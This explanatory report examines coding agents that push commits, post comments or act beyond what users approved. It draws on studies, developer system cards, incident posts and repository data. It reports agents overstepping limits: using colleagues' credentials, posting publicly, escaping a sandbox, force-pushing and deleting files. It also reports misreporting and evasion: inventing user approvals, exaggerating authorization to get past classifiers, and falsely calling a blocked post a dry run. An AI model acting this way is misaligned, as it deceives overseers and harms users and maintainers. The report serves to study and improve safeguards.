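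Lim and Neo used a more realistic audience. They took the openings of 100 real coding sessions and had one model continue each session by simulating both the user and the computer. The model under test acted as the agent. With three models and three situations, there were 900 runs.

In one situation, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6, although some of the edits changed only comments or notes. Reviewers often ask questions in review threads, and an agent with the same tendency might respond to "Why does the service wait 30 seconds?" by changing the wait.

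In another experiment, the user asked the agent to push the work and open a pull request. The user's own login failed, but a colleague's login was available. The agents used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. The tendency may be stronger than these counts suggest, because in some sessions the agent never came across that login.

In one of these sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened the pull request from the colleague's account. The simulated user objected that this would notify the colleague's team and credit the colleague with the work. The user then asked whether the agent could close the pull request or whether the user should deal with it after regaining access. The agent recognized that closing it would mean using the colleague's account again, and closed it without asking.

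## Developers' own tests and internal monitoring

Anthropic's staff tried Claude Opus 4.6 on their own projects before its release in February 2026. When a user asked for a pull request on GitHub, the model used credentials it had identified as someone else's instead of asking the user to log in. Anthropic describes the case in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a document that explains how it tested the model and what it found.

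Unlike outside researchers, developers can watch agents work in the company's own repositories, where the pushes and messages are real, and examine what happens inside the model as it acts. However, they also choose which tests to run and which cases to publish.

The models that followed Opus 4.6 included Claude Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran most of the tests described here on the Mythos versions.

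### Posts, messages and imagined approvals

In another session, Opus 4.6 needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It used the user's Slack account to ask a bot in a public channel, where colleagues could see the message. The staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but this is poor evidence that the user wanted it to post messages at work.

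Anthropic reports in the Mythos Preview model card that an early version was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it as a public gist, against the user's intent. In a security test, a simulated user told an early version to try to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions.

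The final version still made some mistakes of this kind. On very rare occasions, it showed employees confidential information by posting it on web pages that outsiders could also open. Anthropic found no sign of malice and added automatic checks to prevent this. The model may well have used the pages as a convenient display without accounting for who else could read them.

With Mythos 5, the problem was more often how the model interpreted its permissions. A user asked it to publish an HTML document, and it also tried to overwrite a separate file. When a classifier blocked the attempt, the model argued that the request covered that file too, though it noted in its reasoning that the request did so "less explicitly". In another session, a person told two agents, one supervising the other, not to edit a running job. Both acknowledged the order, but the supervised agent then cited an instruction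 from its supervisor as approval to edit the job. Claude Code's warning that messages between agents don't count as user confirmation addresses this mistake.

In at least one case, Mythos 5 invented a message in which the user confirmed a change to an experiment, and then made the change. Anthropic says people who tried the model before its release also reported rare cases in which it hallucinated a user's request or approval for something risky. An instruction to ask first can't prevent this, because the agent proceeds as if the user had already answered. A permission prompt is safer in this respect because the harness waits for the user's actual response.

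Models overstating their permission was still a problem in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around a safety classifier or a broken permission check by exaggerating what the user had authorized. In simulated tests, it was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit limit, which is another reason for developers to write "don't push or reply" instead of leaving it implied.

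### What the monitoring rates measure

Anthropic has other Claude models read its staff's sessions to find cases that nobody reports. For Opus 4.6, a monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code. Anthropic gave no incident rate for that model but described occasional incidents, such as taking login tokens without permission. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic was monitoring most of its internal traffic.

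The rates Anthropic has published since then are very low. For Mythos Preview, attempts to get around a restriction appeared in less than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). Clearly dishonest acts and unauthorized transfers of data, such as the public web pages, each appeared in less than 0.0002%. For Mythos 5, getting around restrictions and overstating permissions each appeared in less than 0.01%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives a ceiling of 0.01% for attempts to get past classifiers or network restrictions and for rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The September card gives the same ceiling for workarounds and cases where the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

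These figures can't show whether the models are improving, because each is only an upper limit. A tenfold rise from 0.0005% to 0.005% would still be reported as "below 0.01%". The figures also leave out anything the monitor didn't recognize.

A bigger problem for pushes and comments is that none of Anthropic's published categories covers an ordinary push or review reply that the user hadn't asked for. Such an action would probably appear in the figures only if the agent had also evaded a restriction, lied or leaked something, so an agent could post six unwanted replies with the user's own login without affecting any of these rates.

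A rate per completion also looks smaller than a rate per session, since an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. If 0.01% of completions involved a workaround and each session had 200 completions, about 2% of sessions would include at least one. When Anthropic searched its internal Claude Code sessions for destructive actions to use in testing Mythos 5, it flagged 1–2% of the sessions. Anthropic calls this rare, but at a company whose developers ran 500 sessions a day, the same rate would mean five to ten flagged sessions a day.

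That share may not apply elsewhere, because Anthropic's staff are not typical users. They probably know better than most people how to word a request, but they also test unfinished models and sometimes give them unusually broad access. Their colleagues are used to working with agents, so a stray message may cause less trouble than it would on a public project. The monitored traffic for Mythos 5 also mixed test transcripts with ordinary work, which makes the rates harder to apply to either.

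### Tests of destructive actions

In its first broad test of this behavior in coding, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 through more than 100 realistic scenarios. Another Claude model graded each transcript from 1 to 10 on six measures. The safety measure covered actions such as force-pushing over a teammate's work, discarding uncommitted changes and skipping pre-commit checks. Opus 4.6 was more cautious than Opus 4.5, and prompting it to check with the user when uncertain made it noticeably safer.

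The same model that produced these good results had used someone else's credentials for a pull request. The safety measure concerned destructive actions such as force-pushes. Opening a pull request destroys nothing, so a model can become more careful by that measure and still post under the wrong name.

Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all six measures. Anthropic also gave it two new tests. In the first, which ran on a computer simulated by another model, the model was partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects, with little time left and nobody available to answer questions. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5% of the time. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card's charts, puts the combined failure rate for Opus 4.5 at 25.0%. The test also penalized giving up, so the model couldn't have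 improved this much just by refusing to work.

The second test used internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as a forceful git operation. Anthropic cut each session off just before the mistake and let each tested model choose the next action. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. These rates are high because every session had already gone wrong once, so they are useful only for comparing models. Even that comparison is uncertain, because Anthropic found that the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions it used.

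Anthropic redesigned this second test for Mythos 5. Each model could now take up to eight actions in a simulated copy of the original session. Anthropic averaged the results over sessions from several models, because a model is more likely to repeat a mistake when it continues one of its own sessions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's mistakes tended to be larger, such as changing a shared database instead of local code, and it more often went beyond the user's request.

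| Model | Test | Result | Can it be compared with earlier results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Over 100 coding scenarios, graded for caution | Better than Opus 4.5 | No, the test was new |
| Mythos Preview | The same suite | Better than Opus 4.6 | Yes, but as scores, not rates |
| Mythos Preview | Simulated task under pressure | Destructive 0.3% of the time | No, the test was new |
| Mythos Preview | One action, continuing a session that went wrong | Destructive in 18–25% of cases | No, the test was new |
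| Mythos 5 | Up to eight actions, continuing a session that went wrong | Similar to Mythos Preview, worse than Opus 4.8 | No, the design and scoring changed |
| Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | No separate test in the card's table of contents | None listed | No |

The broadest published result for the last two models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, comes from an automated audit in which one model puts another through simulated situations and a judge scores the tested model's behavior. Opus 5 had the best overall score of any Claude model up to July. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The overall score combines many kinds of misconduct, including helping people who want to cause harm, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer unwanted pushes.

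Such tests can also miss a model's most worrying behavior, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. The company kept the model out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours while several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments, and the teams then recommended going ahead. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic explains that its automated tests cannot easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where an agent has the most opportunity to affect other people.

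Claude models also did much of the testing. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 simulated the computer's responses and judged the actions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that models from one family may agree because they share assumptions. In its audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as investigators and judges, and found no sign that either favored its own model. This check is useful, but it can't detect an assumption that both models share. If Claude models tend to classify a review reply as harmless, a Claude judge may too.

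A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to tell real sessions from artificial copies, the model was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is less of a problem in internal monitoring. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 0.3% of a sample of about 2,700 responses from real Claude Code sessions, compared with 7.6% in its audit. The monitored cases are therefore better evidence of how the model acts in practice, though the published rates are hard to interpret.

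### Creating the missing issue

In another series of tests, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 impossible tasks in ordinary programs, which it operated through their windows and buttons. The right response was to tell the user that the task couldn't be done. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, the model created the repository and an issue, then tagged it. When it couldn't find an email it was supposed to forward, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. On a real project, either action could give other people a false record that appeared to come from the user.

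Opus 4.6 did this more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged it. In coding, however, prompting reduced some of its excess initiative, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly. In an updated version of the test, Mythos Preview overstepped less and responded much better to instructions, although it too sometimes created a missing issue so it could tag it. Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but instructions still helped.

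### Signs that the model registers the problem

An agent may make unwanted posts and pushes because it doesn't notice that other people will see the result or that a rule forbids the action. If so, clearer warnings should help. Anthropic tested a broader form of this idea by examining the models' activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it produces text. One method identifies features, patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany a particular concept, such as a security risk. Another uses a trained model to describe the activations in words.

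In one session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and push a signed commit. The model correctly reported that it didn't have the signing credentials. The user replied, "But you did it before!", and the model began searching the computer for credentials it hadn't been given. Features associated with security risks and unsafe code were active during the search. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that the model represented them as wrong.

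In another session, a classifier blocked the model from turning off permission checks in a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way around it. Features for evasion and policy violations were active, but the descriptions of its activations suggested that it treated the workaround as legitimate. A model can apparently represent an action as breaking a rule and still treat it as justified by the task.

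In the opening summary of an early version of the Mythos 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic writes that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The detailed findings, however, report evidence of this only in some cases. Anthropic also warns that its method for describing activations can invent details, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about that idea. The cases are therefore good evidence that the model can have some representation of the problem, but much weaker evidence that it knowingly decides to break a rule.

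Experiments that changed the activations directly give somewhat firmer evidence. When researchers strengthened the feature for unsafe code in the session about the signed commit, the model often refused to continue. When they weakened it, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the misconduct more likely, and only a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic interprets this to mean that a weak signal can bring a forbidden option to the model's attention, while a strong one also triggers its reluctance to take it.

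Reasoning before acting also generally made destructive actions less likely. Strengthening patterns linked to caution and careful analysis led to more reasoning and fewer destructive actions, while strengthening those linked to calm and relaxation had the opposite effect. These experiments used early versions of the model, in which the behavior was more pronounced. A harness might encourage such reasoning by making the agent write down who will see a comment before posting it, although Anthropic didn't test that.

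Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the same model before the later stages of training, using sessions cut off just before a misaligned action. Overeager behavior was more common after the later training, while destructive actions were slightly less common. The company traced some of the behavior to training examples that rewarded very similar behavior. The comparison is rough because the earlier model wasn't yet trained to work as an agent.

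Unwanted posts have different causes. When Mythos Preview put confidential information on a page that outsiders could open, a reminder about who could see it might have been enough to prevent the mistake. In another case, a user had told an early version of the model to take only read-only actions. The model needed information that it could get only by posting a GitHub comment, so it tried to post one with a command that also printed a note saying this was a dry run and nothing would be posted. The comment stayed off GitHub only because the command was blocked, and the model then claimed the attempt had been an accident. The false note suggests that the model had already registered that posting was off limits, so a reminder would probably not have helped.

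A model may also continue misconduct it seems to have already started. The UK AI Security Institute gave models prewritten sessions in which they appeared to have begun undermining AI safety research. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 continued to undermine the research 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 continued a session that included reasoning, its own reasoning did not match its output in 69% of cases. The institute cautions that models may never encounter such prewritten actions in real use, so the test doesn't show how often a coding agent would behave this way in ordinary work.

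## Incident reports and records from real repositories

People usually learn about unwanted pushes and posts in ordinary use from users' complaints on forums and blogs. These complaints can show in detail how a mistake happened, but not how often such mistakes occur, because users rarely post about sessions in which the agent asked first. Most complaints also rely on one person's account rather than a full log. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes but has published only a few examples.

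The failures that make the news tend to be deletions. Information Age reported, for example, that an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. An unwanted push or post is easier to miss because it often destroys nothing, and the work may be good.

### Approvals and rules that didn't hold

In *Agent began pushing code without permission*, a Cursor user describes authorizing a commit and a push by clicking a "run" button in the chat. Ten minutes later, the agent committed and pushed again without being asked. The user had expected to approve anything that went to `main`, where everyone with access to the repository could see it. The post doesn't mention any repair.

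The agent may have treated the earlier approval as covering later pushes, but a permission prompt should still have stopped the push. Cursor's reply suggests that no prompt appeared because the editor, under one of its settings, may run git commands in a sandbox without asking. Cursor advised turning automatic running off, although the user said that no setting had changed. The incident seems to have required two separate faults, the model's decision to push and the missing prompt.

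Another Cursor user had written a rule that prohibited commits without express authorization and limited each authorization to a single commit. According to *Agent commits on its own without my express instruction*, the agent committed anyway in the middle of unfinished work. It also amended the previous commit on `main`, which the team had already deployed. The user was running a December 2025 version of Cursor. They had seen this happen with various Claude models and recalled Grok Code doing it too.

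Amending replaces a commit with a new version, so the user's copy of `main` no longer matched the deployed one. Colleagues wouldn't have seen the difference until someone pushed, and the post doesn't mention a push. Git would have rejected an ordinary push, so the user would have had to recover the original commit or overwrite the shared one.

### Steps the agent treated as implied

In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, a developer describes leaving OpenAI's Codex running overnight in a virtual machine to find out why some firmware stalled in Wokwi, a program that simulates small hardware boards. The agent couldn't solve the problem, so it used `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, to open an issue in Wokwi's public repository under the developer's name. The issue publicly exposed logs, file paths and details of the developer's setup.

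The developer found out in the morning. When Wokwi's maintainer asked whether the problem was solved, the developer explained what had happened and closed the issue. The maintainer took it well and was curious how people use Wokwi with agents.

The agent's interpretation of its task was plausible. The developer had wanted it to "even escalate problems when stuck", and reporting a bug to the people who maintain the software is an ordinary way to do so. The instruction didn't specify whether escalating meant telling the developer or the public. The developer now recommends letting agents draft such posts but having people publish them.

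A similar misjudgment at Meta had more serious consequences. In March 2026, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on Meta's incident report. The Verge reported that the answer was meant only for the engineer, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*.

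The advice was also wrong. An employee who followed it exposed company and user data to unauthorized staff for about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. A Meta spokesperson replied that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee should have checked the advice. That is a reasonable point about the exposure, but colleagues could act on the analysis before the engineer who had asked for it had a chance to read it. A rule that blocks only irreversible actions might have allowed the post, since a forum post is easy to delete.

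The cause is least certain in a case where nothing went wrong with the code. In *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me*, kody-w (2026) describes being complimented on a pull request that kody-w knew nothing about. The pull request added a dark color theme to Gastown, an open-source tool by Steve Yegge, in 338 lines across six files. The project had merged it on January 25, and the pull request's description ended with a note that Claude Code had generated it.

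kody-w concludes that Claude Code did this by itself, perhaps during a session on another project, but doesn't know when or why. The reconstruction also has a gap. It has Claude Code copying the repository to kody-w's account before opening the pull request, yet the copy dates from January 26, the day after the merge. Without a log of the session, nobody can rule out that some loosely worded request led to the contribution.

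Even so, the account suggests that there are more of these incidents than complaints show, because nobody has a reason to report an unrequested contribution that goes well. The maintainers were satisfied, the code stayed in the project, and kody-w might never have found out without the compliment.

### A repair that emptied two branches

The most detailed account is a developer's August 2026 post on the blog of the software company Karakun. The developer had asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to write a script to tidy a build configuration file. Claude then wrote a test for the script that imported it, and importing the script ran it. The script cloned two real repositories, wrote a broken configuration file to each and pushed to both `main` branches.

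Claude noticed the failing build and tried to undo the commits without asking. It was working in a shallow clone, which contains only the latest commit. With no earlier commit to compare against, git treated that commit as having created every file in the project, so reverting it deleted them all. Claude committed and pushed the result without looking at the diff, removing 151 files from one branch and 723 from the other.

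One of those pushes also started a production deployment on Vercel, a hosting service. The build failed, so Vercel kept serving the old version of the site. Claude then made full clones, restored both branches and told the developer what it had done. No data was permanently lost, and the developer worked alone on these projects, so no teammates were affected.

The original request was to write and test a script. The first push was an accident, and requiring Claude to ask before pushing would probably not have prevented it, because Claude didn't know it was pushing. Claude made the second push deliberately to try to repair the broken file, when it could have reported the problem and waited. The auto mode classifier allowed every step, since importing a file and reverting a commit each look harmless on their own.

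Two weeks later, in another repository, Claude amended a commit and tried to push it with `--force-with-lease`. Git refused because the remote branch might have changed. Claude immediately retried with plain `--force`. The push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit, so nothing was lost, but Claude hadn't checked this before pushing.

The developer then tested some safeguards in throwaway repositories. With no rules about git, the agent pushed a routine change straight to `main`. With a written rule requiring a pull request, it made a branch instead. But when the prompt described a production outage with the whole team blocked, it broke the rule in 2 of 7 runs. Both pushes contained a correct fix, and the agent had apparently treated the emergency as an exception to the rule.

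Next, the developer added a pre-push hook, a small program that git runs before each push. The hook blocks risky pushes if it detects a marker that Claude Code or Codex leaves in the environment of every command the agent runs. Scripts inherit the marker, so the hook can stop a push hidden inside a test, which a list of permitted commands would miss. In six more runs of the emergency, the agent pushed to a branch and stopped for approval every time. It did the same in twelve further runs with an override available, even when the prompt included its location.

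These are small samples from one developer's setup, and an agent can bypass the hook by removing the marker or using `--no-verify`. The developer ranks branch protection on the server above both the hook and the written rule. However, the agent uses the developer's login, so exempting the developer from branch protection also exempts the agent. Giving the agent its own account would solve this and keep its mistakes from appearing under the developer's name.

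The tests also revealed a weakness in `--force-with-lease`. It checks whether the remote branch has changed since the local copy last recorded its position, but any fetch updates that record, including one an editor runs in the background. After a fetch, the developer's test push went through and discarded two commits. Adding `--force-if-includes` makes git check that the local branch has incorporated the remote commits.

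When the developer gave the original task to an agent with no rules, the agent wrote a safe script in all five attempts. A single incident, however well documented, is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agent would repeat the mistake.

### Faults in the harness

Sometimes a comment appears in the wrong place because of a fault in the software around the model, not in the model itself. In *Cursor Agent replies to wrong threads in GitHub*, a user had a cloud agent open a draft pull request and then left several comments within a minute. Cursor replied "Taking a look" to each, but in the wrong threads. Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and reported it to the responsible team. These placeholder replies did little harm, but a reply such as "Fixed" in the wrong thread could lead a reviewer to drop an objection that nobody had dealt with.

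Claude Code reportedly replied to its own pull-request comments four times in one session. *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*, by Mercer, retells a user's bug report from August 7, 2026. The user had Claude Code watch two pull requests and answer reviewers. Its replies appeared under the user's name, and the monitor treated them as new reviewer comments, so Claude answered them. The suggested fix is to ignore any comment that ends with Claude Code's own label. The account is secondhand, and Mercer is a pen name used by a company that sells tools for agents.

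In July 2026, Claude Code version 2.1.198 added an unannounced 60-second timer to its question tool, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*. If the user didn't answer in time, the harness instructed the model to proceed using its best judgment. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* reports that this happened three times in one day while the developer was still thinking about the options.

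Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool, apologized and explained that users had complained about questions holding up long jobs. He hadn't really intended the tool as a safety gate, though he acknowledged some people relied on it as one. Anthropic turned the timer off by default two releases later.

The timer never applied to permission prompts, so pushes that needed the user's approval still waited for it. But a user who allowed pushes and relied on the model to ask first had no such protection. An agent could have correctly asked whether to post six replies, received no answer, and posted them. That agent would still get credit for asking in studies that count questions.

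### What pull-request records can show

Public repositories provide a much larger sample than complaints do. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that agents made in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one person both reviewed the work and added commits. Another 9.8% had one human reviewer and no human commits. The remaining 11.3% involved two or more people.

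Small teams used agents the most, but even there one person usually handled each pull request, Raida told Help Net Security in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. Pull requests were merged at nearly the same rate whether one person was involved (81.2%) or several (80.3%). These figures don't cover what happened after the merge, so they can't show whether a second reviewer catches more mistakes.

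If one person normally directs the agent and handles its work, asking that person before a push may be the only human check before others see the code. GitHub records the push and the account that made it, but not whether the agent asked first, because any approval would have happened in a terminal or editor.

An agent's work can also be recorded as its user's. Raida and Hou identified agents' commits by looking for words such as "claude" or "copilot" in the author name, committer name and commit message. If a user has turned off Claude Code's attribution lines, the agent's commits may count as the user's. A reply the agent posts through the user's login also counts as human participation. Some of the 78.9% may therefore be cases where the agent did both jobs.

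Comparisons with human work have the same weakness. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) defines a human-authored pull request as one in which agents left no detectable traces, so a pull request from an agent that pushes under its user's name without a label counts as human-authored.

Raida and Hou's results mostly describe how people used Codex in the middle of 2025. Raida and Hou drew on a collection called AIDev, and *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists its contents. Codex made about 80% of the collection's pull requests from the three agents they studied, and Claude Code made less than 2%.

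A smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked only at Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with it, and 54.9% of those merged went in without changes. This is good evidence that the code was often useful, but not that the user wanted it sent, since kody-w's contribution would count as a success by the same measure.

A merge does not prove that someone read the code closely. In a sample of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 (22%), and bots wrote some of those comments. Someone may have read the rest and had nothing to add, but *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) notes that repository rules can also merge a pull request automatically, without clear approval from anyone.

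In the thread *CLA Bot and AI Agents?* on Python's discussion forum, a contributor asked what to do about a pull request that was stuck because GitHub's Copilot had co-signed the commits. Python requires contributors to sign a license agreement, which a bot can't do. One reply noted that the co-signature appears when the agent itself runs `git commit`, and asked whether the person then knows what the commit contains, which the repository doesn't show.

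### What happens to review comments

Records of review threads are more useful for judging what "address the comments" involves. Many of the comments now come from other agents. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, and developers' responses to them. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. They often rejected comments because the problem wasn't real, someone had already raised it, or the suggestion was outside the scope of the change.

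An agent that carried out every such comment would make many changes its user would have rejected. The sample includes only comments that developers answered, so the rejection rate for all comments could be higher or lower. Even so, the rate in the sample is a good reason to have the agent sort the comments and say which ones it thinks are wrong before it changes anything.

Correctly making the change a reviewer asks for is also hard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which an automatic system turned reviewers' comments into working code changes at most 31% of the time. An agent that replies "Done" after every attempt could therefore post several false statements under the user's name, although newer models may do better.

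The same overview cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Each round can involve another push and more notifications.

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) put 38.5% of about 19,000 reviewers' comments on agents' work in a category for correctness, logic and new features. Another 10% were about undoing something, such as requests to revert a change or messages abandoning the work. Some of these may be responses to changes nobody had asked for, but the category doesn't separate them from responses to ordinary mistakes.

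People also ask fewer questions about an agent's code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code sought to understand it, compared with 17% of their comments on agents' code. Reviewers may have learned that an agent's explanation is worth less than an author's. If so, they may give an agent's answer too much weight when it appears under the developer's name.

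### How maintainers have responded

Maintainers of open-source projects, who decide what goes into the code, often work unpaid and can't choose who writes to them. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that AI-generated contributions have outgrown many projects' capacity to review them. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security bugs after a flood of poor AI-written ones, according to a news story cited in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026).

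Refusing an agent's contribution can also cause problems for maintainers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, describes closing an agent's pull request. The agent then researched Shambaugh online and published a post accusing the maintainer of gatekeeping.

Most projects that have written a policy on AI accept AI-assisted work. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 policies, mainly by searching 2,000 popular repositories. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it, while 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. The most common measures against low-quality contributions are closing pull requests quickly, banning users and prohibiting fully autonomous agents. The study didn't test whether anyone follows the policies.

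A ban applies to the account that posted, so the developer whose agent wrote to Wokwi could have lost access to a project over an issue the developer had never seen. A disclosure rule is also hard to follow for someone who doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

*You can contribute if you* (2026) proposes principles for acceptable contributions. One is that using AI must not shift an unreasonable share of the checking and explaining onto maintainers. Another is that it must not mislead maintainers about how much effort and understanding went into the work. An agent that posts text before its user has read it is likely to violate both, even if the text is accurate.

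People disagree about whether pull requests can survive this. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found 44 documents that took a position. Twelve would restrict who may submit pull requests, 11 would replace them with something else, and most of the others would keep them with new tools or additions. One proposal is the prompt request, in which an outsider submits instructions for an agent instead of code, and the project's members decide whether to run them.

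GitHub now offers the restrictive approach as an option. In February 2026 it added settings to control access to pull requests, and in June it added a limit on open pull requests from people without write access, according to *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026). Projects can exempt contributors they trust. The limit protects maintainers from a stranger's agent that sends dozens of pull requests, but it would probably have allowed the single pull request that surprised kody-w. It also doesn't restrict an agent working for a colleague, who already has write access.

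In October 2025, GitHub began letting developers call Copilot into a person's existing pull request. GitHub explained at the time that Copilot would put its changes in a separate pull request, leaving the original untouched until the developer merged them. Copilot now pushes to the existing branch, which is quicker but less cautious, because reviewers can see the changes before the developer has accepted them.

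The software project Shelf limits what its agent may do according to who wrote a comment. In Shelf's *PR Review Loop*, the agent checks each automated reviewer's finding against the current code, fixes those that are still valid and commits the result. It also replies to the bots and resolves their threads. It leaves pushing and all human reviewers' comments to the developer, so it never answers a colleague in the developer's name. People watching the pull request still receive its replies to the bots.

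## How well human approval and automatic review work

Shelf's rule helps only if the developer reads the agent's work before pushing it, and permission prompts also depend on the developer paying attention. Anthropic and OpenAI have published results for automatic review, which replaces review by the user. Anthropic has also tested how well human reviewers perform.

### What users do with permission prompts

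In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the March figure at 93%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval before starting work. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake, since some users may simply dislike the design. Still, the gap suggests that people read plans but often approve commands without reading them.

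Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. About half of those active in the terminal have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That works for a bad edit but less well for a GitHub comment, because GitHub has already sent the notification emails by the time the user notices.

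User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files, so a more attentive user might not have done any better.

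### A planted dangerous command

To measure how often people catch a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded whether the tester did.

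Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the commands the classifier allowed, so having them check those commands as well would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits what researchers have long found with browser warnings. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated exposure to a warning can reduce attention to it, and the way a warning is presented also affects how people respond. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

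The 13.6% may not apply directly to developers at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. A developer who sees a force-push to the company's repository has more reason to stop and read. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The study doesn't report how many of the testers' ordinary commands the classifier would have blocked, so it compares only one of the two kinds of error.

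People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands such as email and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on automatic review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Compared with the rule writers, the people who approved every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the unrequested actions, and automatic review blocked 14.5 points more. Human approval therefore worked about as well as automatic review, or slightly better.

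The rule writers let through 148 of about 245 unrequested actions, so they blocked roughly 40%. That implies that the people who approved each action blocked about 60%, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a shell command. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't requested, so participants had good reason to pay attention. In a real coding session, a developer might approve a hundred harmless commands before a bad one appears.

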